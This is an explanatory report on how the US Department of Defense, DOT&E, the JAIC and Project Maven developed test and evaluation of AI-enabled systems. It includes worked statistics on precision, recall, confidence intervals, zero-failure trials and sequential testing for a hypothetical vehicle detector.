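The division's head, Sandra Hobson, was more specific about AI than the annual reports had been. In her slides for a talk on 1 December 2021, *How is T&E Transforming to Adequately Assess DOD Systems* (Hobson, 2021), she said that testing systems that learn over time and work with people would need virtual ranges that combine real equipment with simulation, and instruments to record a system's behaviour and play it back. Testers would also have to manage data over the system's whole life, partly to prevent "data poisoning", in which an enemy tampers with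 the examples a model learns from.

Hobson also called for tools to deal with "complex/stochastic behaviors". Stochastic means involving chance, and this is the closest the office came to calling AI "nondeterministic", a word that appears in none of the five annual introductions from 2018 to 2022. Hobson's slide does not specify where the randomness arises.

By then the office was also working with the JAIC on a joint roadmap for testing AI and autonomy. The JAIC's test chief, Pinelis (2021), in *Progress in Test and Evaluation of AI-enabled Systems in the DoD*, presented its seven points on 29 October 2021:

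1. Integrate testing over a capability's whole life, "cradle-to-grave".
2. Improve existing test methods and develop new ones.
3. Invest in infrastructure, data tools and other shared solutions.
4. Set up systematic processes and common architectures.
5. Build a workforce competent in both AI and testing.
6. Form long-term collaborations with other agencies, industry, universities and allies.
7. Use research and those collaborations on unsolved problems, such as responsible AI, cybersecurity and simulation.

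The first point would have carried out the "entire life-cycles" part of the "reliable" principle, and the second is an admission that the methods were not ready. Pinelis gave no dates, budgets or responsible offices for any of them, and she described the roadmap as something the two offices "are building". The office also described it as work in progress in its fiscal 2021 summary, where it named the under secretary for research and engineering as a third partner. It explained there that it could not simply borrow companies' methods, which were informative but did not cover systems that operate in degraded conditions and inform decisions critical to national security.

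Pinelis's slides also give a rough idea of who was doing the work. She credited the director's office, among others, with research on how people and AI systems work together and on sequential test design, in which testers choose each test based on the result of the last one. Sequential design could be valuable for a learned model. If a truck detector fails in glare, for example, testers can use the next few runs to find the brightness at which it starts to fail. The lists of test frameworks and of tools mention the JAIC on most lines but never mention the director's office.

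The services were still waiting for guidance three years after Behler promised it. In its reply to the fiscal 2021 report, printed in DOT&E's *Service Comments*, the Army wrote that for AI, machine learning and robotics "we look forward to DOT&E level policy".

### Guertin's strategy

Guertin wrote in DOT&E's *Director's Foreword* that he took office on 20 December 2021. In June 2022 he signed a new strategy with five pillars: test the way the forces fight, deliver working weapons sooner, improve survivability, "pioneer T&E of weapon systems built to change over time", and build up the test workforce. AI fell mainly under the fourth pillar.

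This pillar dealt with a problem that Behler's reports had barely discussed in connection with AI. In DOT&E's *Director's Introduction* to the fiscal 2022 report, Guertin wrote that the office would work out "how and when to test systems that have evolved substantially after fielding", and that this mattered especially for systems with AI, autonomy or machine learning. DOT&E's *Executive Summary* for the same year explained that testers must keep monitoring AI systems after fielding, including in the theatre of war, to guard against distribution shift, though it did not use that term.

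One proposed aid was the digital twin, a computer model of a particular real system on which testers can try a change first. Guertin cautioned that twins would not replace live tests, and that a live test would probably be needed whenever a twin's results differed substantially from those in the field. The office told Congress that the department had no agreed definition of a digital twin for operational testing, and that only about 7 per cent of the programs under its oversight had one or were developing one. Twins are also harder to use with machine learning, because simulated pictures differ slightly from real ones, and slight differences can be enough to change a model's output.

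Guertin counted AI among the five largest gaps in his workforce's skills, so Behler's complaint of two years earlier still held. The office wrote that it "plans to issue policy" on testing software and AI-enabled systems, four years after Behler's first promise. A manual on the subject did not appear until December 2024.

### The briefing to the National Academies

The office gave its most candid account of its position in a briefing to the Academies committee studying AI testing for the Air Force. The speaker, M. Crosswait, said the department was "not where we need to be" even on machine learning.

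The date of this briefing is uncertain. The committee's footnote gives 28 September 2023, but the Academies published the report that same month, and their reports go through outside review before publication, so the year is much more likely a mistake for 2022. The chapter contains no firm proof, but it cites the office's fiscal 2021 report for its cyber work, as one would expect of a passage drafted in 2022. Either date supports much the same conclusion about the end of 2022, because if the office lacked test designs for AI in September 2023, it is unlikely to have had them nine months earlier.

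Crosswait said the department had very few operational uses of AI, if any, almost no agreed best practices, and almost no past military studies of AI testing. He acknowledged that the office's "tried-and-true" test designs were insufficient for AI-enabled systems, and that it did not have equally proven designs to replace them. He also asked "How much testing is enough?" for systems that learn, but did not answer the question.

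He was clearer about the purpose of the tests. He told the committee that a primary aim was to make sure that "intolerable outcomes" did not occur, and that each system would need its own definition of intolerable. If a truck detector feeds a targeting system, for example, commanders might accept that it misses one truck in ten, but mistaking a school bus for a missile launcher even once could be intolerable. An overall error rate does not distinguish between these mistakes. Testing for intolerable outcomes is limited because people can only list the disasters they have thought of, and learned models tend to fail in ways that nobody listed. The office seems to have recognised this, since it was also studying how to test for unexpected outcomes, including at the edges of the conditions a system was built for.

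The committee recorded that the office was also analysing how to account for black-box models, how to choose and judge data for training and testing, how to measure whether users trust a system to the right degree, and whether a model can transfer from one mission to another.

The office already relied on red teams, friendly hackers who attack a system during its operational test, and it intended to examine attacks on AI in a similar way, especially where lives or missions depended on the system. At the time of the Academies report, it managed no red teams for AI. Crosswait also suggested keeping a reserve of training data, like the ammunition stocks kept for war, so that engineers could rebuild a model after an enemy had corrupted the data or attacked the model itself.

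The office's firmest recommendation was to run an operational test before fielding any substantive update to a system on which a mission or lives depend, especially one that can lead to the use of lethal force. The committee agreed and proposed a shortened test, possibly in a digital twin. In principle this added little to the department's 2020 instruction, which already covered material upgrades, but it is hard to decide which updates to a learned model count as substantive.

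Based on experience from Project Maven and the JAIC, the committee expected the amount of retesting to depend on the scope of the change, with most later versions needing less than the earlier ones. It was more optimistic than the two RAND interviewees who expected a full evaluation after every retraining. Both views can be partly right. Software can cheaply rerun every old picture through the new version, and testers can save the expensive trials with crews for updates whose scores or purpose have changed. That works as long as the old pictures include the conditions that matter.

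The committee credited the director's office with an initial roadmap for redesigning tests around AI. It concluded that the office lacked the resources and expertise to go "beyond vision" to immediate use across the department, and that the underlying knowledge did not yet exist. It found that the office had published no formal, department-wide guidance on testing AI, and advised the Air Force to borrow the CDAO's playbooks until such guidance appeared. The CDAO was also supplying its test frameworks to the director's office.

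### Did the office judge any AI system?

The director's power came mainly from overseeing a list of programs, which numbered 237 at the end of September 2021 and 243 a year later. In fiscal 2022 the office approved 68 test plans and disapproved 3. A finding that an AI system had failed its operational test would have mattered more than any strategy.

The directors and their staff did not identify any program as AI-enabled or report a verdict on one in any of the five introductions. The follow-on test reports that DOT&E sent to Congress in fiscal 2021 include ones on sonar software, an air-to-air missile, the Bradley fighting vehicle, the military's medical records system and a small drone, and the titles of those reports don't mention AI either.

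This is weak evidence that no AI program was on the list. A report on a vehicle or a drone could cover a learned component without naming it in the title. For fiscal 2021 the office also produced a controlled version of its annual report, with details it left out of the public one. The department had no list of its AI systems, so the director's staff may have been overseeing learned models without knowing it. But Crosswait's description of operational uses as "very few, if any" suggests there were not many.

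The office also had less information about the programs most likely to contain AI, such as prototypes and demonstrations. In fiscal 2022 the services had 105 programs on accelerated routes, and the office received and reviewed test strategies for 53 of them. The year before, 35 strategies were unavailable to it. Behler reviewed the oversight list in 2018 and issued criteria for adding and removing entries, but neither he nor Guertin described using his discretion to add an AI project.

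Most of what the office did about AI was therefore preparation. It paid for research, created a division, helped with the JAIC's roadmap and wrote a strategy. In April 2023, DOT&E (2023) published an implementation plan that called for continuous evaluation of AI's "operational and ethical performance". That October, the office's chief AI officer, Alexander (2023), still listed "defining test adequacy" for AI-enabled systems among its research priorities in *DOT&E Initiatives for Adequate Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems*. She warned that the services might field AI before testers could define and carry out adequate tests. By then, her office was piloting its ideas on four use cases, including a light robotic combat vehicle and unmanned underwater vehicles.

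## How did Project Maven and the JAIC test AI?

Project Maven had models to test years before the operational test director's office offered any guidance. Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up the project in April 2017 to get machine learning into use quickly, beginning with drone video. The team bought computer vision algorithms from companies, trained them on the department's data, and used them to find, classify and follow objects that analysts would otherwise have spotted by eye. The project later took on translation, face recognition, radar images and documents captured in the Middle East and East Africa.

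The first members of the Maven team had no experience of testing AI, according to the case study in the National Academies report. They relied heavily on the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Army and Air Force research laboratories and several companies. Researchers elsewhere in the department had test procedures, but each group had devised them for its own project, and most of those projects were far from fielding. The case study describes Maven's procedures in some detail but doesn't name vendors or give scores. It is partly an insider's account, because Jack Shanahan, who led Maven before he became the JAIC's first director, sat on the report's committee.

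About a year into Project Maven, Jane Pinelis became its head of testing. A statistician, she had worked with the operational test director's office while at the Institute for Defense Analyses, and had earlier led the design and analysis of a Marine Corps study on women in combat roles. According to *Yevgeniya “Jane” Pinelis*, a short biography from the aerospace engineering society AIAA, she directed the developmental testing of Maven's models and oversaw the operational tests and the tests of people working with the models. She adapted standards from outside the department, including those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, because the department had few of its own.

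### Scoring a vendor's model

According to the National Academies committee, Maven's staff first searched the department's databases of formal requirements for requests that automatic video analysis could meet. This tied each purchase to an official need. Nobody had set formal requirements for model accuracy, so the team wrote its own benchmarks for each algorithm.

Vendors supplied their own test results, and Maven tested every model again on data the vendors had never seen. To test a vehicle detector this way, people first draw a box around each vehicle in a set of video frames, which the testers withhold from the vendors. The test harness then runs the model on those frames, and the model draws its own boxes.

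Testers usually decide whether the model's box is correct by calculating its intersection over union, which is the area it shares with the person's box divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Suppose the person's box is 40 pixels wide and 20 high, and the model's box is the same size but sits 10 pixels to the right. They share 30 × 20 = 600 pixels and together cover 800 + 800 − 600 = 1,000, so the ratio is 0.6. The model's box counts as finding the vehicle if the testers require a ratio above 0.5, but as both a miss and a false alarm if they require 0.7.

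The committee called this ratio "more of a parameter than a metric". A vendor and a tester who choose different cut-offs will report different scores for the same model on the same video, which is a good reason to have one party do the scoring. Maven's testers used the hits, misses and false alarms to calculate precision, recall, f-scores (which combine the two) and mean average precision. Mean average precision averages over the kinds of object and over how confident the model must be before it draws a box. It is useful for ranking models, but a good average can hide one kind of vehicle that the model almost never finds, so the team also looked for the conditions in which each model failed.

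The National Academies committee reported that one developer working on Maven built a test system that cut the time needed to evaluate vendors' models from months to hours. The committee did not name the developer or say what had taken months. The figure may be the developer's own, since the committee had heard from the companies that do this work. The time saving is believable for this narrow job, because once people have labelled the frames and agreed on the scoring rules, running another model takes only computer time.

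Faster scoring also lets a vendor try more often, which can spoil the test. If a vendor submits 20 versions of a detector, each of which would find 80 per cent of vehicles in the long run, and the harness scores each version on 400 vehicles, chance alone will typically move a score by about two percentage points. The best of the 20 will then look, on average, nearly four points better than it is. Real versions would share many mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but the vendor's score can still be inflated even if no test frames leak. Testers can guard against this by keeping some data that no version has faced. *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), from the JAIC's successor, the CDAO, gives test teams similar advice about dividing data between training and testing: "you will almost certainly get it wrong the first time, so save data".

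The speed-up applied only to testing a model's accuracy in isolation. The committee found that such tools focused heavily on computer vision and did not yet cover whole systems.

### From the laboratory to the users

After scoring a model, the team tested it with other software in the Maven Integration Lab and then in live flights. Maven and the operational users made the final decision together, mainly by agreeing on whether the model had performed adequately under operational conditions compared with existing methods that used no AI. Since none of the users had worked with AI before, Maven's staff also translated the scores into terms they could understand. For instance, "recall of 80 per cent" could be explained as the detector missing one vehicle in five.

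The comparison with existing methods was a sensible test because it measured whether the unit would be better off. However, an agreement reached after the trials is weaker than a signed test plan. Maven was responsible for both fielding AI quickly and testing it, so it had an incentive to pass a model that was nearly good enough. The committee acknowledged that loose requirements could lead to overly broad specifications or contracts that did not match users' needs, but it thought constant contact between developers, testers and users would substantially reduce these risks.

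Maven's team would field a first usable version of a model, then improve it using users' comments and new data. This approach suits machine learning because, as the National Academies committee noted, early versions of a model often perform worse than the system they are meant to replace. It also makes the first users part of the test, which is tolerable for an analyst checking video but much less so for anyone aiming a weapon. Maven also tried to write performance requirements into its contracts with AI companies, but never entirely settled how to do so.

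### An update that scored worse

The best evidence that Maven's testing influenced decisions is an episode from 2019–20 described in the National Academies case study. A vendor had delivered an update to a computer vision model already in use. Every earlier update had improved on every measure, but this one scored below the version it was due to replace. The team repeated the tests with more data, and the results did not improve.

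The users needed the update immediately. The team could have fielded it on the assumption that the test was flawed, but held it back until somebody could explain the scores. A detailed analysis showed that the vendor had lost several key data scientists over a few months. Their replacements knew the model less well and had sent a version without testing it enough. That version would not have performed acceptably in operation. After the model was improved, retrained and tested again, it went into service.

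The committee concluded that the government needs its own testers, or disinterested outside ones, to check what vendors report. The episode supports that conclusion and shows how useful it is to compare an update with the previous version. Maven had no formal figure for acceptable accuracy, but testers don't need one to see that an update is worse than the model already in use. When a unit gets its first model, there is no previous version, so the only comparison is with people working without AI.

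This is still a single case, and it reflects well on the people who reported it. The case study does not report how many good updates Maven's tests delayed or how many bad ones they let through, so readers cannot tell how reliable the tests were.

### What the JAIC took over

Shanahan included a test directorate in the JAIC's original structure because of what he had learned at Maven, and Pinelis became the directorate's first chief. She developed Maven's procedures into a template for setting test requirements, scoring models during development and retesting updates. The Academies committee described this template as the accepted standard. In August 2020 she said that the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, was helping her create "automated and repeatable testing", as MeriTalk's *JAIC TE&A Chief Says GSA CoE Helping With Repeatable Testing Tech* (2020)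 reported.

In a May 2020 blog post, the JAIC said its test team performed algorithm, system and operational testing "on every AI product". The team was working with the center's six mission initiatives, which built its AI applications, and was still trying to recruit testers and analysts. The post did not list tests of how people use a product as a separate kind of testing, although Maven had run them. By Pinelis's October 2021 talk, those tests had their own framework, making four kinds of testing in all.

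She described the process as "tailorable", with each step scaled to what the mission required. A tool that predicts when a truck needs new brakes could pass through quickly, while a tool that helps choose targets would need far more testing. A hypothetical detector that draws boxes around vehicles in drone video can illustrate what each step contributes. An analyst watches the video and reports every vehicle that uses a stretch of road.

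### Testing the algorithm

Algorithm testing checks whether a model gives the right answers on data it has not seen. Like Maven, the JAIC used a test harness, and it used the same kinds of measures. It bought the harness for its logistics initiative, to run vendors' models on representative test data and produce recommendations on which to field. It planned to extend the harness to its other initiatives and eventually to testers across the department.

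Suppose the vendor of the vehicle detector tests it on daylight video and reports that it finds 80 per cent of the vehicles. In the JAIC's withheld video, a tenth of the vehicles appear at dusk, and the detector finds only half of those. Its overall score is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 50 = 77 per cent, a drop small enough to overlook. The testers see the problem only if they score dusk separately. The engineers can then collect dusk video and retrain the model until it finds 80 per cent in both conditions.

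In this example, the developers learn from the test what data to collect next as well as whether to field the model. The CDAO later drew the same lesson, writing that test results are critical for deciding which data to collect and label. It also warned test teams to expect their initial measures to be the wrong ones. That makes it hard to fix a pass mark in a contract, and it partly excuses Maven's failure to settle the matter.

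### Testing the system around the model

A detector that scores well on a test computer must still work inside an analyst's workstation, with a live video feed, a map display and a network. Pinelis listed five qualities to check at this stage:

- functionality: the system can do the work it is for
- reliability: the probability that it performs correctly for a given length of time
- interoperability: it can connect and communicate with other systems, even those of different manufacturers
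- compatibility: it can share an environment with other applications
- security: testers look for its vulnerabilities and weaknesses

The detector might count pixels from the top left corner of the picture while the analyst's display counts from the bottom left. Every box would then be the right size but in the wrong place, so a truck near the top of the screen would be marked near the bottom. Algorithm testing would not reveal this, because the test harness and the model use the same convention. This is an ordinary software fault that interface tests will find quickly. Running the map display and the detector on one computer might similarly cause a memory shortage, which is a compatibility fault.

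Reliability is harder to define for a learned model than the list suggests. The standard arithmetic works for crashes. If the software fails at random, on average once in 50 hours, the chance of a 12-hour shift without a failure is e^(−12/50), or about 79 per cent. But "performs correctly" could also mean that the detector finds every vehicle. If it finds 80 per cent of them and 20 pass during the shift, the chance that it misses none is 0.8^20, or roughly 1 per cent. No learned model would count as reliable for long by that definition. Testers therefore have to decide before they start which wrong answers count towards the accuracy score and which events count as system failures. "Reliability" in this sense is also much narrower than "reliable" in the department's ethical principles.

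Security looks like the weakest part of the process. Testers know how to check a workstation for ordinary weaknesses, but an enemy could also attack the model, for example by painting a pattern on a truck that makes the detector ignore it. In her list of research under way, Pinelis credited work on adversarial testing to DARPA and to MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, and did not name the JAIC. None of the seven frameworks she listed was specifically about attacks on models, though a framework on another subject could have included them, and her outline of operational testing did call for a variety of threats. The JAIC was also arranging to buy adversarial testing from companies, but it was at least not obvious who was responsible for dealing with attacks on the model.

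### Testing the analyst and the detector together

The third kind of testing concerns the person using the system. Pinelis organised it around the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a description of decision-making in combat that is familiar to American officers. Put in terms of the analyst watching the road, the needs are these:

1. To observe and make sense of the situation, she needs information that is accurate, relevant, on time and presented in a form she understands.
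2. To decide, she must be able to judge where and how to use the detector.
3. To act, she must be able to make it "do what I need and intend it to do".

Under these headings Pinelis listed more than 40 topics, including over-trust and under-trust, workload, how easily a person can take back control, and whether users know the system's limits. Another was "off-label" use, a medical term for using a product in an unapproved way. This matters for the "reliable" principle, which covers testing only within defined uses. If analysts start using the vehicle detector to count boats, they are using it in a way it was not tested for, and watching them work is one of the few ways to find out.

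A detector's accuracy score does not predict how well an analyst will do with it. For example, an analyst who reports 85 of every 100 vehicles when working alone might report more or fewer when using a detector that finds 80.

| How the work is done | Vehicles reported, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 85 |
| Detector alone | 80 |
| Analyst checks only the boxes and wrongly rejects one in 20 | 76 |
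| Analyst searches the whole picture and also uses the boxes | up to 97 |

The last figure assumes that the analyst's misses and the detector's are independent, so that both overlook only 0.15 × 0.20 = 3 per cent of vehicles. In the third row, the analyst trusts the boxes and no longer searches the rest of the picture, so the unit does worse than it did before it had the detector. The model and the software are the same in both rows, so neither algorithm testing nor integration testing could reveal the difference. It comes from the analyst's habits, which depend on training, fatigue and the design of the screen.

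The National Academies committee proposed that one sign of success is that the person and the AI together do better than the person alone, the AI alone, or the previous version of the combination. To measure this, testers also have to run the task without the AI, which takes more time and more analysts. The committee admitted that such measures were hard to formulate and found that the Air Force had no standard process for formulating them.

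The committee also reported that staff at Maven and the JAIC had found that when they added AI as a "sidecar" to an older system, the improvements, however impressive, eventually levelled off. To get more, the developers would have had to redesign the system and the division of work around it. Testing the analyst and the detector together can reveal such a plateau, but getting past it may mean replacing the workstation.

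### Small tests on the way to a big one

The last step, operational testing, focuses on the unit's mission. For a weapon, it traditionally culminates in one large event, the initial operational test. Pinelis wanted to precede that event with smaller, more frequent tests, which she called tactical testing. Each would stress one aspect of the mission, and together they would cover several environments and a variety of threats.

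For the vehicle detector, the testers might spend two days at a desert range with one analyst and a few trucks. A month later they might repeat the exercise with dust and decoys, then with a poor video link, and then with a full headquarters that acts on the reports. Suppose that in this last test the analyst, who now works well with the detector, reports twice as many vehicles as before. The headquarters sends a second drone to confirm each report, but it can do that only four times an hour. Reports pile up, and officers start to ignore the older ones. Convoys get through as often as they did without the detector, even though the detector, the software and the analyst all did well in the earlier tests.

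Pinelis also thought that the kind of decision a system makes affects how to test it. She distinguished perceptual decisions ("What?"), procedural decisions ("How?") and executive decisions, which set goals. The vehicle detector makes only perceptual decisions, which a tester can check against labelled video. A drone that plans its own search route makes procedural decisions, and several routes may be equally good, so the tester has to judge the result of the search. Testing a system that makes executive decisions, such as which road matters most, would require experienced commanders to judge whether its choices were reasonable, and they might disagree. Pinelis did not spell out these differences, but something like this probably explains why she thought the distinction mattered.

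She also accepted that testers cannot test everything and that some failures will be unexpected, so the system needs to fail in a "graceful" way. If the video feed breaks up, the detector should warn the analyst that the road is no longer visible. Simply showing no detections would be dangerous, because the analyst could think the road was empty.

Tactical testing suits learned models well because it involves users early, finds problems while they are still easy to fix, and can be repeated after retraining. But combining the results is difficult. If the engineers retrain the detector between the desert test and the dust test, the two results come from different models, and the testers need evidence that the new version still does what the old one did. Rerunning the old video provides only part of that evidence, because it cannot show how the analyst would have reacted to the new version.

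The plan also assumed that tactical tests would lead to a formal operational test. Since most of the department's AI came in outside the major programs, a JAIC product might go through several tactical tests without ever reaching the operational test or the independent agency that would run it. The JAIC's own testers worked for the same organisation as the teams whose products they tested. Maven held back an update that users wanted, which suggests that such testers can be firm, but does not show that they always were.

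### Results for JAIC products

The JAIC's blog post, Pinelis's talk and the Academies report give no test scores for any JAIC product and describe no changes that the JAIC made to one after a test. The JAIC announced in 2020 that its harness would support recommendations for fielding logistics models, but the post did not include a recommendation. The closest documented case is the delayed update to Maven, the older project.

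There are good reasons to withhold test results. Vendors treat their models' performance as commercial information, and publishing the conditions in which a detector fails would help an enemy hide from it. The second reason is strong for a model that looks for vehicles but much weaker for one that supports logistics. Without published results, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the JAIC's four kinds of testing caught failures in real products that Maven's simpler routine would have missed. The case for the process rests on its logic and on Maven's use of earlier forms of each part.

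### Frameworks, from 2021 to 2024

In her October 2021 talk, Pinelis divided the department's work on AI testing into research, resources and frameworks. The frameworks were guidance intended to let non-experts make "reasonable first passes" at parts of a test plan. She listed seven and the organisations behind them:

| Framework | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Testing AI-enabled systems in general | JAIC and a department working group |
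| System integration | JAIC |
| Human-system integration | JAIC, Carnegie Mellon University, two national laboratories |
| Operational and "tactical" testing | JAIC |
| Testing for responsible AI | JAIC |
| Assurance cases | Institute for Defense Analyses, a department centre for test statistics, the British defence laboratory |
| Effectiveness of trustworthy autonomy | Institute for Defense Analyses |

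Pinelis presented all seven as tools that "we are building". She did not label any as a draft or as finished, so it is safest to assume that all were still in progress. Some were further along than others. The Institute for Defense Analyses, for example, had published its *Trustworthy Autonomy* paper in 2020. For the JAIC's own frameworks, Pinelis gave main headings and lists of measures in the talk, but no pass marks or worked test plans.

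She was optimistic about the pace of progress. She said that five years earlier the field had consisted of "boutique solutions" and high-level theory, and that two years earlier it had begun to produce research and frameworks others could reuse. She expected it to be spreading across the department in 2023. That year the National Academies committee still found no well-established set of standards for testing AI in the Air Force or the department as a whole. It did see projects that tested rigorously, but each used its own standards. By then the CDAO's playbooks were available to all government agencies.

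CDAO (2024) publicly announced four frameworks on 20 May 2024, which cover models, human-systems integration, systems integration and operational testing. These match the four kinds of testing that Pinelis had described, and the systems integration framework covers the same five qualities in the same order. The model framework goes beyond Maven's accuracy scores to include data integrity, bias, resilience and monitoring for drift after fielding. The operational framework covers the traditional questions of effectiveness, suitability and survivability.

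The 2021 list had separate frameworks for assurance cases and responsible AI, but this release did not. The CDAO called the four frameworks a first step and promised to follow them with guidebooks, "codebooks" and studies of special subjects. The developmental test office then drew on the frameworks for its own guidance, and the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) has a section on them.

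## How much testing is enough for a learned model?

The JAIC's frameworks listed things to measure but set no pass marks, and the operational test director's office had not answered its own question about how much testing is enough. In June 2022, participants at a workshop for the Air Force study described earlier discussed what counts as "good enough" but did not settle the question, according to the National Academies' *Testing, Evaluating, and Assessing Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Systems Under Operational Conditions* (2023). Dave Coppler of the 46th Test Squadron recalled that on active duty he had simply compared a new system with the one the unit already had. The study committee later wrote, similarly, that users will judge an AI system against the performance they had before it arrived. It added that the right amount of testing depends on urgency, risk and scale, among other things.

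A tester needs to know how many trucks to put in front of the camera. Statistics can partly answer this, mostly with methods that are decades old. But terms such as "F1 score" and "false positive" were new to many of the Air Force's testers, according to a remark at the workshop.

### Precision, recall and F1

Testers calculate precision, recall and F1 (the most common f-score) from the counts of hits, false alarms and misses:

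- precision = hits ÷ (hits + false alarms)
- recall = hits ÷ (hits + misses)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Suppose a detector is tested on 1,000 vehicles, finds 840 of them, and raises 210 false alarms. Its precision is 840 ÷ 1,050 = 0.80, its recall is 840 ÷ 1,000 = 0.84, and its F1 score is 0.82.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two. A detector that flags everything might have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.05. The ordinary average is 0.53, which looks passable, but the F1 score is about 0.10. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, though they are equally important in few missions. A detector with precision 0.80 and recall 0.84 scores 0.82, and so does one with precision 0.84 and recall 0.80, which misses more vehicles.

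Precision also depends on how many vehicles the test contains. If the 1,000 vehicles appeared in 100 hours of video, the detector raised about two false alarms an hour. Suppose most of these were rocks and sheds. On a quiet road where ten vehicles pass in 100 hours, the same detector would find about eight of them and still raise some 210 false alarms, so its precision would fall below 4 per cent. A contract that demands a precision of 0.80 therefore means little unless it also specifies how much traffic to expect.

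Errors in the labels distort the scores too. If the people who labelled the video overlooked 50 vehicles that the detector found, those 50 count as false alarms. Correcting the labels would raise both precision and recall to 0.85. Thomas Strat of DZYNE Technologies, a company that builds autonomous aircraft, told the workshop that no single measure is best for every situation and that the quality of the labels makes a big difference.

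### The same detector in snow

An overall score can hide a weakness in one condition, as in the earlier dusk example, and it can mislead when a mission's mix of conditions differs from the test's. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 vehicles were in desert and 100 in snow, and the detector found 800 in desert and 40 in snow. Its recall is 0.89 in desert, 0.40 in snow, and 0.84 overall. On a mission with half its vehicles in snow, it would find about 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.64 of them. The overall figure is correct only for missions with nine desert vehicles for every snow vehicle.

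The snow figure is also uncertain, because it rests on only 100 vehicles. The usual approximation for a 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.40 ± 1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 100), or roughly 0.30 to 0.50. If testers repeated the exercise many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true recall. The same calculation gives 0.87 to 0.91 for the desert and about 0.60 to 0.69 for the half-snow mission. The testers would need about 1,000 vehicles in snow, ten times as many as they had, to estimate recall there to within three percentage points.

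Even that interval is too narrow if the 100 vehicles came from a few flights. Vehicles in one convoy share the same light, camera and depth of snow, so a detector that misses one is likely to miss the others. Suppose the vehicles came in ten convoys of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 between vehicles in the same convoy. Then the 100 vehicles provide only as much information as 18 independent ones, and the interval runs from under 20 per cent to over 60. The problem is worse with video, because consecutive frames are nearly identical, and a test on 50,000 frames may cover only a few dozen situations.

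Coppler's comparison with the existing system also needs large samples. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a new detector with a recall of 0.84 beats an old one with 0.80, testers need about 1,400 vehicles for each. Running both detectors on the same video reduces that number. This is easy with software, but human analysts get tired and remember what they have already seen.

### Three hundred successes in a row

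A detector that misses one vehicle in six needs a different kind of test from a system that must almost never fail, which engineers have long tested by counting consecutive successful trials. A trial might be one flight, and a failure might be an unacceptable error, such as marking a school bus as a missile launcher.

If the system succeeds with probability R on each trial, the chance that it succeeds n times running is R multiplied by itself n times, or Rⁿ. Testers choose n so that a system with an unacceptable R would rarely get through. Calling the confidence they want C, they set Rⁿ = 1 − C and take logarithms:

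n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(R)

To show 99 per cent reliability at 95 per cent confidence, a system needs 299 straight successes. The formula is n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.1, rounded up to a whole trial. For 99.9 per cent reliability it needs 2,995. The number of trials is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so each extra nine of reliability requires about ten times as many.

Passing is good evidence that a system meets the requirement, but a system that meets it can easily fail. One whose true reliability is 99.5 per cent, comfortably above the requirement, has only a 22 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. Testers can agree beforehand to allow one failure, which raises the number of trials to 473, but they shouldn't relax the rule after seeing a failure.

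The formula assumes that the trials are independent, that they come from the conditions of use in the right proportions, and that the probability of success stays constant. Two hundred and ninety-nine flights over the same desert on clear mornings support a claim only about flights in those conditions. The assumptions also fail if an enemy learns which situations the system gets wrong and creates more of them.

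Retraining breaks the last assumption, because the 299 successes are evidence only about the version that flew. A unit that flies ten test flights a day would need about 300 days to show 99.9 per cent reliability. If engineers retrain the model every month, each version gets about 300 flights, which is enough to show 99 per cent reliability but not more.

Repeated attempts weaken the result, as they do a vendor's accuracy score. Suppose a program retrains its model after every failure and restarts the count. If every version fails one flight in a hundred, each has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 299 straight flights by luck, and after 14 versions the odds are about even that at least one has passed. The final report would show only the 299 successes unless somebody had recorded the earlier failed attempts.

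Discarding all the old evidence seems wasteful when the new version is nearly the same as the last one, so testers could give old trials partial credit. According to Freeman and Kerr's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), researchers working for the operational test director's office developed Bayesian methods for combining contractor, developmental and operational results with simulation. The basic idea can apply to retraining. If testers agreed to count each of the old version's 299 flights as half a flight by the new one, they would need only about 150 more. Choosing the discount is hard because the only sure way to know how much of the old evidence still holds is to test the new version. The discount should probably be small after a minor update and close to total after a change of sensor.

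### Stopping early

Fixing the number of trials in advance wastes trials when the answer becomes clear early. Sequential testing lets testers decide after every trial whether to accept the system, reject it or continue. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the standard method in the United States during the Second World War.

Suppose users will accept a detector with a recall of 80 per cent and want to reject one with 70 per cent, with a 5 per cent chance of error either way. A test of fixed size needs about 200 vehicles. In Wald's sequential test, the testers keep a running score that starts at zero. They subtract ln(0.80 ÷ 0.70) = 0.134 for every vehicle the detector finds and add ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.405 for every vehicle it misses. They reject the detector if the score reaches +2.94, which is ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05), and accept it if the score reaches −2.94.

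With this rule, 23 hits in a row are enough to accept a detector and eight misses in a row to reject it. A detector with a true recall of 80 per cent needs about 100 vehicles on average. One that finds only 40 per cent, like the example in snow, needs fewer than 20, so the testers learn within an afternoon that it has failed. Detectors with a true recall between the two limits take the longest to test, at about 160 vehicles on average, and an unlucky run can exceed the 200 of the fixed test.

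Testers have to set the boundaries before the first trial. If they run an ordinary test at the 5 per cent significance level, check the results five times along the way and stop as soon as they seem conclusive, they have about a 14 per cent chance of declaring a difference that isn't there. They should also mix the conditions or keep a separate score for each, because if the first 60 vehicles are all in desert, the rule may accept the detector before it has been tested in snow.

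Sequential testing suits learned models in one respect, because a failed version goes back to the engineers quickly and cheaply. Like the zero-failure rule, it has the weakness that a model retrained halfway through the test needs a new score. The director's office researched a broader version in which results also determine the next test condition. This version is better at finding where a detector fails, but when testers deliberately seek out failures, they can no longer read the detector's average recall directly from the results.

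### Covering the combinations

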